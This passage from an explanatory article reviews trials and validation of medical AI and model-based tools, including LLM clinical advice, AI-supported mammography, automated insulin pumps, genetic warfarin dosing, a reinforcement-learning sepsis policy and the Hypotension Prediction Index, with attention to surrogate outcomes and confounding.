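Only the reductions in missing medication and missing instructions were larger than chance would easily explain. After the advice, the physicians also judged slightly more planned tests useless (10 per 100 patients, up from 8).

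Academic physicians who had not met the patients were more impressed. They reviewed 59 cases, using the on-site physician's notes and the test results. Abaluck and colleagues had chosen these cases because the on-site physician thought the first plan was especially harmful or saw a large difference between the two plans. The cases are therefore not typical, but they can be used to compare the two kinds of reviewer.

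| Reviewers of the same 59 patients | Plans with an error before advice | Change, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Academic physicians | 63% | −16 |
| On-site physicians | 93% | −4 |

Chance could explain the improvement the on-site physicians saw, but not the one the academic physicians saw. Much of the disagreement seems to concern patients with high blood pressure. The LLM led health workers to do more about it, and the academic physicians expected a greater benefit to patients from this than the on-site physicians did. The on-site physicians may have known that a patient was unlikely to keep taking the tablets. But the academic physicians had more training and may have been right about the long-term danger.

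The researchers offered patients with relevant symptoms laboratory tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary infection, since the results would not depend on either group's opinion. They then checked which patients the health workers had planned to test.

| | Malaria | Urinary infection | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a positive result | 15 | 15 | 49 |
| Health worker planned to test them, before advice | 13 | 2 | 4 |
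| Health worker planned to test them, after advice | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Physician planned to test them | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Unneeded tests, before advice | 300 | 25 | 37 |
| Unneeded tests, after advice | 278 | 38 | 60 |

("Unneeded" means that the patient had no relevant symptoms or had a negative result. Doctors often have good reason to order a test that turns out negative.)

The LLM's advice led to fewer unneeded malaria tests but more unneeded tests of the other two kinds, and it barely changed how many sick patients the health workers would have tested. The table also shows that the on-site physicians were an imperfect standard, since they would have missed 45 of the 49 patients with anaemia.

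### Choosing which advice to follow

The Nigerian health workers could reject bad advice but were not very good at recognizing it. The LLM suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient. Abaluck and colleagues used another LLM, GPT-5, to classify each suggestion by whether it would bring the plan closer to the physician's.

| Effect of the suggestion | Suggestions per patient | Followed per patient | Share followed |
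|---|---|---|---|
| Closer to the physician's plan | 1.98 | 0.74 | 37% |
| Further from it | 1.32 | 0.44 | 34% |
| Unclear | 0.45 | 0.09 | 19% |

Of the changes health workers made, 58% brought their plans closer to the physician's, compared with the 53% expected if they had followed suggestions at random. They did best with general advice, such as what to tell the patient, where 75% of the changes were helpful by this measure, compared with 43% for laboratory tests.

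Missing information explains some of the bad advice. When the researchers gave the LLM the physician's description of the patient instead of the health worker's, its suggestions about tests improved. But the LLM still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan further from the physician's. Either the physicians' notes also left out important facts, or the LLM drew different conclusions from the same facts.

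### Breast screening in Sweden

Trials of breast screening have measured outcomes closer to patients' health. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this method or to one that used AI and compared how many cancers each method found and missed.

The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI never cleared a woman on its own. It also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to check, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

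*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the mammograms were read by one radiologist instead of two. For every 1,000 women, that means 900 mammograms read once and 100 read twice, or 1,100 readings instead of 2,000. This would reduce the workload by 45%, and the measured reduction was 44%.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final figures. The number of cancers found at screening comes from an earlier analysis described in *Augmentation or erosion?*

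| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, although Lund University announced fewer missed cancers in its headline. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI did pass the test the researchers had set in advance for being no worse, which was that it could not plausibly raise the rate by more than 20%.

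The evidence that AI increases the number of cancers found at screening is much stronger, but the value of that increase to patients is less certain. With AI, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have appeared before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm.

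The share of cancers found at screening does not settle this. Suppose that all 1.4 extra cancers were harmless and that AI prevented no interval cancers. The share would still rise to

6.4 / (6.4 + 1.76) = 78%,

which is most of the improvement from 73.8% to 80.5%. Lund University reports that most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, which doctors generally want to find early. But the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the cancers were harmless.

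Even if AI had no effect on health, Swedish hospitals could benefit from needing fewer readings. An English trial may measure AI's benefits more precisely. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### Insulin pumps that adjust themselves

Some of the clearest gains have come from systems based on physiology. An automated insulin system reads a person's glucose every few minutes, uses equations to predict where it is heading, and adjusts an insulin pump. (Manufacturers often call these systems "hybrid closed loops", but they mean that the pump runs partly by itself while the person still has to enter meals.)

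Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) tested such a system in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*. They randomly assigned 112 people to the automated system and 56 to an insulin pump and glucose sensor without it. The main outcome was the share of time that glucose stayed between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/litre.

| | At the start | During the trial |
|---|---|---|
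| Automated system | 61% | 71% |
| Pump and sensor | 59% | 59% |

The adjusted difference in time in range was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day. Time with low glucose also fell slightly, so the system did not achieve this simply by giving everyone more insulin. Time in range is a surrogate outcome, and six months is too short to see whether the system prevents blindness or kidney disease. But high glucose over many years is a known cause of both, so this surrogate is more convincing than a rating of a doctor's notes.

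The system also has two advantages that AI Consult lacked. It acts on its own predictions, so nobody has to read its advice and decide whether to follow it, and if it gives too little insulin, the next glucose readings show the mistake.

In *Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas* (2024), Kovatchev and colleagues compared an existing controller, which chooses insulin doses using equations that model the body, with a neural network trained to imitate it. Fifteen people with type 1 diabetes used each version for 20 hours in a hotel, in random order. Glucose stayed in range 86% of the time with the network and 87% with the original. The network needed about a sixth as much computation, which could be useful in a small device.

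Like the network that learned from simulations of blood flow, this one copied a model based on physiology. The trial shows that a network can reproduce the controller's decisions, but leaves open whether a network that learned only from patients would do as well. With 15 people and 20 hours, it was also too small and short to reveal rare, dangerous errors.

### Antibiotic doses in intensive care

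Model-based dosing has been less successful with antibiotics. Critically ill patients clear these drugs at very different rates, so a standard dose may be too low for one patient and too high for another. Software can recommend a dose by combining a patient's blood measurements with equations for how the drug spreads through the body and leaves it.

The DOLPHIN trial tested dosing software in eight Dutch hospitals. *Model-informed precision dosing of beta-lactam antibiotics and ciprofloxacin in critically ill patients* (Ewoldt, Abdulla and colleagues, 2022) compares 189 patients whose doses followed the software's recommendations with 199 who received standard doses.

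| | Model-based dosing | Standard dosing |
|---|---|---|
| Median days in intensive care | 10 | 8 |
| Drug concentration on target, day 1 | 55.6% | 60.9% |
| Drug concentration on target, day 3 | 59.5% | 60.4% |

Chance could explain the longer stay. The last row is more revealing, because the software did not bring more patients to the target concentration. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether reaching the target helps patients. It does show that a sensible model can fail in practice, perhaps because a patient's kidney function changes while the hospital is still measuring the blood sample and preparing the next dose.

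Reaching the target drug concentration more often may not improve patients' outcomes. In a German trial from the same year, Hagel and colleagues adjusted doses of the antibiotic piperacillin using daily blood measurements. Concentrations were on target 37% of the time, compared with 15% with fixed doses. Deaths within 28 days were somewhat lower (21.6% against 25.8%), but with only 249 patients, chance could easily explain the difference. Organ function was about the same in both groups.

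### Two warfarin trials that disagreed

Whether a hybrid appears to work can depend on the comparison group. Warfarin prevents blood clots, but too much of it causes bleeding, and the right dose varies greatly between people. The drug acts on a protein encoded by the gene *VKORC1*, and an enzyme encoded by *CYP2C9* helps break it down. A regression can use this knowledge to estimate a starting dose.

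Gage and colleagues (2008) fitted such a formula to patient data in *Use of Pharmacogenetic and Clinical Factors to Predict the Therapeutic Dose of Warfarin*. Each copy of a common *VKORC1* variant lowers the predicted dose by 28%, and each copy of one *CYP2C9* variant lowers it by 33%. If someone would otherwise need 5 mg a day but has one copy of each, the formula predicts

5 × 0.72 × 0.67 = 2.4 mg.

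The formula explained just over half of the variation in the doses that patients needed. A formula without the genes explained about a fifth. In 2013, two randomized trials tested whether using genes to choose doses helped patients. Both measured how much of the time a patient's blood clotted at the right speed.

| | COAG, United States | EU-PACT, Britain and Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,015 | 455 |
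| Comparison group | Formula without genes | Standard starting doses |
| Time in range with genes | 45.2% | 67.4% |
| Time in range without genes | 45.4% | 60.3% |

EU-PACT found a clear benefit and COAG found none, probably mainly because their comparison groups were dosed differently. In EU-PACT, the patients with genetic testing also received doses adjusted for facts such as age and body size, while the comparison group started on standard doses. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from adjusting for those facts. COAG adjusted for them in both groups, so its comparison isolated the effect of adding genetic information.

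The trials also enrolled different populations. Almost all of EU-PACT's patients were white, while about a quarter of COAG's were Black. Black patients in COAG spent 35.2% of the time in range with genetic dosing and 43.5% without it. The formula's biology was correct but incomplete. It included variants common in people of European ancestry but left out others that affect warfarin doses in people of African ancestry, and this omission did the most harm to Black patients.

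The much better dose predictions also mattered less than one might expect, because doctors measure how fast the patient's blood clots and correct a poor starting dose within days.

A larger trial later found that genetic dosing had a benefit even over a formula that didn't use genetic data. Gage and colleagues (2017) studied about 1,600 older patients who were having hip or knee replacements. Bleeding, clots, dangerously slow clotting or death occurred in 10.8% of those with genetic dosing and 14.7% of those dosed by the other formula. Most of these events were abnormal blood tests rather than actual bleeding or clots. Most of the patients were white, so the trial does not remove the concern about Black patients.

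### Comparison groups and older models

Most of these trials tested only augmentation. The table shows how much the comparison groups differed.

| Tool | Comparison group | Main measure | Group managed by the model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM in Kenya | Officers without the LLM | Treatment failure | No |
| LLM in Nigeria | The same health workers before advice | Quality of the plan | No |
| AI in MASAI | Two radiologists | Interval cancers | No |
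| Automated insulin | Pump and sensor | Time in range | Partly, since the person still entered meals |
| DOLPHIN software | Standard doses | Days in intensive care | No |
| Genetic warfarin dosing | Standard doses or a formula without genes | Time in range | No |

In Kenya, the failure rate might have been lower or higher if patients had received exactly what GPT-4o recommended. Testing this would have meant giving some patients unsafe treatment, because the panel judged 4% of the red alerts it reviewed to be unsafe or inappropriate.

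Screening allows a safer test, because radiologists and an AI can read the same images. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone found 2% fewer, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. Both results met the researchers' standard for being no worse than two radiologists. Adding a radiologist to the AI therefore seems to have helped, although the study mainly compared each option with two radiologists.

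In the ADVICE4U trial (2020), Nimri and colleagues randomly assigned 108 young people with diabetes to have their insulin pump settings adjusted every three weeks on the advice of either an automated system or specialist physicians. Glucose was in range 50.2% of the time with the system and 51.6% with the physicians, so the system met the trial's standard for being no worse than the physicians. The trial had no group in which physicians used the system's advice, so it can't show whether the two together would have done better.

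Another problem with the LLM trials is that their models are already old. OpenAI first released GPT-4o in May 2024. The Nigerian study finished in May 2025, and the Kenyan trial ended that July, with results appearing in 2026. In Microsoft's test on difficult cases, o3, released in 2025, did far better than GPT-4o, and models have improved since then.

A newer model would probably give better advice, but patients might not benefit as much as its test scores suggest. In Kenya, the panel already considered 92% of the red alerts it reviewed safe and appropriate, yet officers fully followed only one in five.

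## Clinical validation: how a discovered relationship is shown to be real

The LLM in the Kenyan trial mostly repeated established medical knowledge. A learned model can also find a relationship that nobody had noticed. Suppose one finds in hospital records that people with high blood levels of a certain protein are more likely to develop kidney failure. Someone who reports this could be making any of four claims, and each needs its own test.

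| Claim | Test | Error that the test removes |
|---|---|---|
| The link is not a coincidence | Data that played no part in finding it | Chance |
| The link holds in other patients | External validation | Quirks of one hospital or period |
| The protein helps to cause kidney failure | An experiment, or a comparison designed to deal with confounding | Confounding, or kidney failure raising the protein |
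| Lowering the protein helps patients | A randomized trial that measures patient outcomes | Treatments that don't work or that do other harm |

External validation is enough for a hospital that only wants to predict who will need dialysis, because a link can be useful for prediction without being causal. Many hospitals used Epic's first sepsis model without this validation. A company that wants to sell a drug against the protein, however, needs a clinical trial.

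### A thousand markers and ten real ones

Suppose researchers test 1,000 possible markers of a disease, of which 10 are really linked to it. Their test detects 80% of real links (its power) and wrongly reports a link for 5% of the other markers (its false positive rate). It will find 8 real markers and 990 × 5%, or about 50, false ones. Only 14% of the apparent discoveries are real, even though the false positive rate is just 5%.

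Repeating the test on new patients removes most of the false markers.

| | Real markers | False markers | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| Positive once | 8 | 49.5 | 14% |
| Positive again in new patients | 6.4 | 2.5 | 72% |
| Positive a third time | 5.1 | 0.1 | 98% |

However, the tests together miss almost half of the real markers. A much stricter threshold in the first test would miss even more. If the researchers accepted only results that chance would produce at most once in 20,000 tries, they would expect almost no false markers but would find only about 1 of the 10 real ones.

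Domain knowledge can improve these odds before anyone runs a test. Suppose experts cut the list to the 100 most plausible markers and keep 8 of the 10 real ones. The first test then finds 6.4 real markers and 4.6 false ones, so 58% of the discoveries are real instead of 14%. If the experts judge poorly and keep only 2 of the real markers, 25% of the discoveries are real, and the other 8 real markers are never tested.

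Testing a relationship on new patients from the same hospital is enough to expose a coincidence, but their data still reflect that hospital's habits and equipment. External validation goes further by using patients from elsewhere. Fan and colleagues describe Delphi-2M, a model that predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases from a person's medical history. Its developers trained it on 400,000 people in Britain and tested it, without changes, on 1.9 million in Denmark.

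Even a test that large does not rule out confounding. The link between asthma and surviving pneumonia could hold in both countries even if asthma is not protective.

### Whether a causal claim needs a mechanism

Philosophers of medicine disagree about what it takes to establish a cause. Russo and Williamson (2007), in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, argued that medicine relies on both a correlation that remains after allowing for confounding and evidence of a mechanism by which the cause produces the effect.

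Williamson (2019), in *Establishing causal claims in medicine*, defends this view by listing thirteen possible explanations for an observed correlation between A and B, only one of which is that A causes B. Another is that both happened to become more common at the same time, as coeliac disease and HIV did. Knowing how the body works helps to rule out such explanations.

He gives two examples from the International Agency for Research on Cancer, which decides whether substances and exposures cause cancer. Two large studies had linked the heaviest use of mobile phones to certain cancers. The agency found only weak evidence of any mechanism, thought chance or bias was the most likely explanation, and did not conclude that phones cause cancer. For aristolochic acid, a substance in some Chinese herbs, the evidence from patients was limited in 2002 and hardly grew afterwards. But the evidence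 for how the acid causes cancer became strong, and the agency concluded on that basis that it does.

The main objection to requiring a mechanism is that doctors have often been right without knowing one. Howick (2011), in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, points out that people took aspirin for a century before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and that general anaesthesia is still poorly understood. Demanding a mechanism can also lead to avoidable deaths. In the 1840s Ignaz Semmelweis showed that disinfection prevented deadly fevers after childbirth, but other doctors rejected his results, arguably because nobody yet knew about germs.

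Plausible mechanisms have also misled doctors. Hormone replacement therapy seemed likely to protect women's hearts, because oestrogen was thought to improve blood fats and widen blood vessels. Studies that followed women for years also found less heart disease among those who took hormones. Then a large randomized trial, published in 2002, pointed to more heart disease among women who took them. Howick mentions a clue that doctors might have noticed earlier, which is that women in the older studies who did not take hormones were also more likely to be murdered. Hormones can't prevent murder, so the two groups must have differed in other ways.

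Williamson replies that his thesis requires evidence that some mechanism exists, not knowledge of its details. Several large, well-run trials that agree can supply that evidence by ruling out other explanations. Howick finds this circular, since the trials then provide all the evidence. Howick seems right that the reply makes the thesis much less demanding. But Williamson adds that trials are rarely good enough to settle a causal claim alone, and that knowledge from laboratories and physiology is usually needed too.

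The arithmetic of the thousand markers can combine the two views. With 80% power and 5% false positives, a positive result multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 80/5, or 16. Evidence about mechanisms helps set the odds before the trial. In 2001 a researcher reported a randomized trial in which patients had shorter hospital stays if someone prayed for them, even though the prayers took place at least four years after their illness. If the odds of such an effect were one in a million before the trial, they are still only about 1 in 60,000 after it. If a drug had even odds of working, the same result would raise the probability that it works to 94%.

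### Drugs that steadied the heartbeat

In the 1980s, doctors reasonably thought that suppressing extra heartbeats after a heart attack could prevent sudden death. Survivors with many extra beats were more likely to die suddenly, and certain drugs suppressed those beats.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether three drugs that suppress extra heartbeats saved lives. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), researchers first gave the drugs to 2,309 patients who had extra beats but few or no symptoms. The drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 patients, and the researchers randomly assigned these patients to a drug or a placebo. They soon stopped testing two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) gives the final figures for those two, covering an average of ten months.

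| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from an irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other deaths | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs caused about 48 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. Every patient in the comparison had already had fewer extra heartbeats on one of the drugs, so the surrogate outcome had improved in all of them. Doctors would have had little reason for alarm, because more than nine in ten patients survived, and non-fatal problems such as fainting and heart failure were equally common in the drug and placebo groups. The harm could be detected only by comparing deaths between the two groups.

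CAST did not show whether extra beats cause sudden death. The beats may only be a sign of a damaged heart, or they may be dangerous but less so than the drugs. The researchers wrote that they did not know how the drugs had killed people, but they could still conclude that such patients should not take them. This supports Howick's view that a good trial can settle what to do before anyone can explain the result.

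### Two drugs for COVID-19

In January 2020, staff at the London company BenevolentAI used a knowledge graph to look for an existing drug that might treat COVID-19. *Expert-Augmented Computational Drug Repurposing Identified Baricitinib as a Treatment for COVID-19* (Smith, Oechsle and colleagues, 2021) describes how they did it.

1. A program read recent papers on coronaviruses and added about 40,000 relationships to the graph.
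2. The scientists asked the graph which human proteins the virus interacts with, and mapped how those proteins affect one another.
3. They noticed a cluster of proteins that help cells to take in material from outside, and guessed that the virus used this route to get in.
4. They searched for approved drugs that act both on those proteins and on the signals behind inflammation, and found 16.
5. They compared the amount of each drug that reaches the blood at normal doses with the amount needed to have both effects.

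The search took 48 hours, and the best candidate was baricitinib, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis. The graph could not have produced this answer alone, because the scientists chose which processes to follow and judged the doses.

Baricitinib did reduce deaths, but the estimated benefit shrank as the evidence improved. The table combines figures from Smith and colleagues with those from *Baricitinib in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)* (Abani, Abbas and colleagues, 2022), which covers 8,156 patients in Britain.

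| Evidence | Reduction in deaths |
|---|---|
| Comparisons of similar patients with and without the drug | 40% to 60% |
| Eight earlier randomized trials of this type of drug | 43% |
| RECOVERY | 13% |
| All nine trials together | 20% |

In RECOVERY, 12.4% of patients given baricitinib died within 28 days, compared with 13.6% of those not given it. That is about 12 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, and the uncertainty range only just excludes no effect. Abani and colleagues suggest that the earlier trials may have enrolled patients who were more likely to benefit. Almost all the patients in RECOVERY were also taking steroids, which reduce inflammation too. One of the earlier trials had missed its main target of stopping patients from getting worse, so its lower death rate was a promising secondary finding that needed confirmation (*Efficacy and safety of baricitinib in hospitalized adults*).

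The trials confirmed that baricitinib helps, but not the whole explanation for why. BenevolentAI's scientists expected it both to reduce inflammation and to keep the virus out of cells. RECOVERY did not measure the virus, and steroids and other drugs that reduce inflammation also save lives in severe COVID-19. The benefit could therefore come entirely from baricitinib's effect on inflammation, which doctors already knew about.

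Hydroxychloroquine had a plausible mechanism as well. This malaria drug reduces the acidity of the compartments in which cells take in viruses, and it had stopped the Covid-19 virus in laboratory cells. But in the RECOVERY trial, 27.0% of the 1,561 hospital patients who received it died within 28 days, against 25.0% of the 3,155 who did not (*Effect of Hydroxychloroquine in Hospitalized Patients with Covid-19*, 2020). The drug clearly did not help, although chance could explain the extra deaths. Hoffmann and colleagues offered a likely reason the same year. They found that chloroquine, a closely related drug, protected the monkey kidney cells often used in such experiments but not human lung cells, which the virus can enter by another route.

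Another team had also used a knowledge graph, and its list of 41 candidate drugs included hydroxychloroquine. Smith and colleagues report that the steroids on that list had some success, but they knew of no randomized trials of most of the other drugs. We therefore can't say how often such proposals are right, especially since baricitinib is famous partly because it worked.

### A sepsis treatment policy learned from records

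A program can also use patient records to learn which treatment to give. Patients with sepsis often need fluids through a drip and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but doctors disagree about how much of each to use. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (2018), Komorowski and colleagues trained such a program on about 17,000 intensive care stays.

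The program sorted patients' conditions into 750 states and the possible doses into 25 combinations. For every four-hour period, it estimated how good each combination a was in each state s:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (value of the best choice in s′).

P(s′ | s, a) is how often patients in state s who received doses a moved to state s′. Survival counts as 100 and death as −100, and the program works backwards from these values. The formula leaves out a small discount for later outcomes. The learned policy picks the doses with the highest Q in each state. On average, it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. In about 79,000 stays at other hospitals, mortality was lowest among patients whose doses had matched the policy.

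This was external validation, but confounding could still explain the result. Doctors tend to give unusual doses to patients who are unusually sick, and if the 750 states leave out some of what makes those patients sicker, the formula will count its effects as effects of the dose.

In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019), Gottesman and colleagues raised a further problem, which is that a large database may contain very few patients who were treated as a policy recommends. Two days of treatment involve 12 decisions. Suppose that doctors agree with the policy half of the time and that each decision is independent. The share of patients treated according to the policy throughout is then

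0.5¹² = 1/4,096,

or about 4 of 17,000. Statistical methods can give these few patients more weight, but the estimate then depends heavily on what happened to them. Jeter and colleagues (2019) examined the policy's advice for individual patients and questioned whether it made clinical sense.

The CLOVERS trial later tested a related idea by randomly assigning 1,563 American patients with sepsis and low blood pressure to a strategy of less fluid and earlier vasopressors or a strategy of more fluid. Patients in the less-fluid group received about 2 litres less over 24 hours. *Early Restrictive or Liberal Fluid Management for Sepsis-Induced Hypotension* (2023) reports that 14.0% of patients died with less fluid and 14.9% with more, a difference that chance could easily explain. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.4 percentage points fewer deaths with less fluid to 2.6 more.

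CLOVERS makes it less likely that giving every patient less fluid and more vasopressor would save many lives. The learned policy instead changed the doses every four hours according to the patient's condition, so it could help some patients by giving more fluid and others by giving less. A trial of two fixed strategies would miss such a benefit. CLOVERS also enrolled patients early in their treatment, whereas the policy was learned from data on patients in intensive care. Researchers would have to randomize the policy's use to find out whether it works.

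### A warning of low blood pressure

The Hypotension Prediction Index, a learned model that Edwards Lifesciences built into monitors for operating theatres, has been through such trials. The index runs from 0 to 100 and warns of hypotension, defined as a mean blood pressure below 65 mmHg. It is a logistic regression on 23 features of the arterial pressure wave, which its developers selected from more than 2.6 million combinations. In the original external validation, it predicted hypotension five minutes ahead with an AUROC of 0.95.

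Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022) doubted that result in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated*. They traced it to how the developers had chosen their cases. The positive cases were moments 5, 10 or 15 minutes before hypotension, whatever the pressure was at the time. The negative cases came from the middle of half-hour periods in which pressure stayed above 75 throughout, so any selected moment with a pressure below 75 had to be a positive case.

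The invented figures below show what this does.

| Current pressure | Hypotension follows | No hypotension follows |
|---|---|---|
| 65 to 75 | 100 | 300 |
| Above 75 | 50 | 1,550 |

An alarm that sounds at a pressure of 75 or less would be right in 100 of 400 cases (25%), with an AUROC of 0.75. If researchers leave out the 300 cases in the top right, the same alarm is right every time and its AUROC rises to 0.83. A model trained on the selected cases would also learn to rely on current pressure, because no other input could improve its predictions below 75.

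External validation did not reveal the problem because at least three later studies selected their cases in the same way. Testing on new patients can reveal an error only if the test does not repeat it. In *Methodological insights on building and evaluating models for early warning of hypotension*, the choice of test data changed which models performed best.

Not all the evidence supports the critics. One study that compared the two directly found an AUROC of 0.926 for the index and only 0.807 for current pressure. Enevoldsen and Vistisen reply that the index's results in that study still look as if they came from selected cases, but they could not explain why the results for pressure did not. A study that avoided the biased selection found an AUROC of 0.768 for the index, but it included only 77 cases of hypotension and did not compare the index with pressure. Mulder, Harmannij-Markusse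 and colleagues later made that comparison in *The Hypotension Prediction Index is equally effective in predicting intraoperative hypotension* and found that a simple pressure threshold did as well. The critics probably have the better case, but the formula is a trade secret, so outsiders can't check how much weight it gives to current pressure.

An index that mostly repeats the current blood pressure could still be useful if it leads anaesthetists to act sooner. In *Hypotension prediction index for prevention of intraoperative hypotension*, a trial with 60 patients, those treated on the index's warnings had much less hypotension than the comparison group. But they were treated when the index rose above 85, while the comparison group was treated only after pressure fell below 65 mmHg. An ordinary pressure alarm set at 75 mmHg might have worked just as well.

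Less hypotension is also only a surrogate outcome. Patients whose blood pressure drops during surgery are more likely to suffer kidney damage, so preventing the drop should protect the kidneys. Two trials tested whether it does. *Year in Review 2025* describes the smaller one, in lung surgery. *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery* (Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues, 2025) reports the larger one, which took place in 28 hospitals.

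| Trial | Kidney injury with the index | Kidney injury without it |
|---|---|---|
| Lung surgery | 5 of 75 (6.7%) | 3 of 71 (4.2%) |
| Abdominal surgery | 28 of 459 (6.1%) | 32 of 458 (7.0%) |

Chance could explain both differences. In the lung trial, the index reduced hypotension, so the failure seems to lie in the next step. In the abdominal trial, the researchers did not collect blood pressure data during surgery, so we can't tell whether the warnings prevented hypotension.

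*Beyond the numbers* (Passos, Melo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that low blood pressure may be more a sign of a vulnerable patient than a cause of kidney damage, much as extra heartbeats may have been a sign of vulnerability in CAST. It adds that patients in the index group received more drugs to raise their blood pressure, and that these drugs can alter blood flow within the kidney. If this is right, even perfect prediction of low blood pressure would not prevent much kidney damage.

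### A drug target proposed by AI

AI has also proposed new drug targets. Insilico Medicine, a drug company, looked for a target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. It used software that combines data on gene activity with published research to rank possible targets, and chose an enzyme called TNIK. It then used generative AI to design rentosertib, a drug that blocks the enzyme.

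In *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (2025), Xu, Ren and colleagues report a randomized trial with 71 patients in China. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest daily dose could on average breathe out 98 ml more air than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 ml less.

This is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 patients. Based on the uncertainty reported for each group, the difference of about 119 ml could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 11 ml to a gain of 248 ml. The trial was designed mainly to check safety, and lung capacity is a surrogate outcome, so a larger trial would have to show that patients live longer or stay out of hospital. Even that would not show that the drug works through TNIK, since it might also act on other targets.

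### Cost, narrow populations and changing models

Trials large enough to settle such questions are expensive. A common rule for the number of patients needed in each group is

8 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates of the outcome in the two groups. To reliably detect a fall in kidney injury from 7.0% to 6.1%, the difference seen in the abdominal trial, researchers would need about 12,000 patients in each group. The trial had fewer than 500. Its results are compatible with the index nearly halving kidney injury or raising it by half.

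RECOVERY recruited its 8,156 patients in under 11 months by testing several treatments within one trial and taking outcomes from routine health records. It also ran during a pandemic that filled hospitals with people who had the same disease, an advantage few other trials have.

Trials also tend to enrol atypical patients and hospitals. Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues could afford to include only hospitals that already owned the index and had experience with it. In RECOVERY, fewer than 1% of the patients had HIV and none had active tuberculosis. Baricitinib works by damping the immune system, so Abani and colleagues warn that its effect on other infections might differ where tuberculosis or HIV is common. Domain knowledge is useful here because no one could have inferred this possible difference from the trial's own figures.

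Unlike a drug, a learned model may be out of date by the time its trial ends, as GPT-4o was when the Kenyan results appeared. FDA guidance finalized in December 2024 allows companies to describe future updates in advance, along with the tests each must pass. These tests can show that a new version predicts at least as well as the old one, but usually not that patients still benefit.

How far an old result applies to a new model depends on what caused that result. If low blood pressure does little harm to the kidneys, a more accurate warning of it will also fail to protect them. But a better model might succeed where an earlier tool failed because its advice was often wrong. Researchers can tell these cases apart only if they record what happened at each step, including whether the prediction was right and how staff responded.
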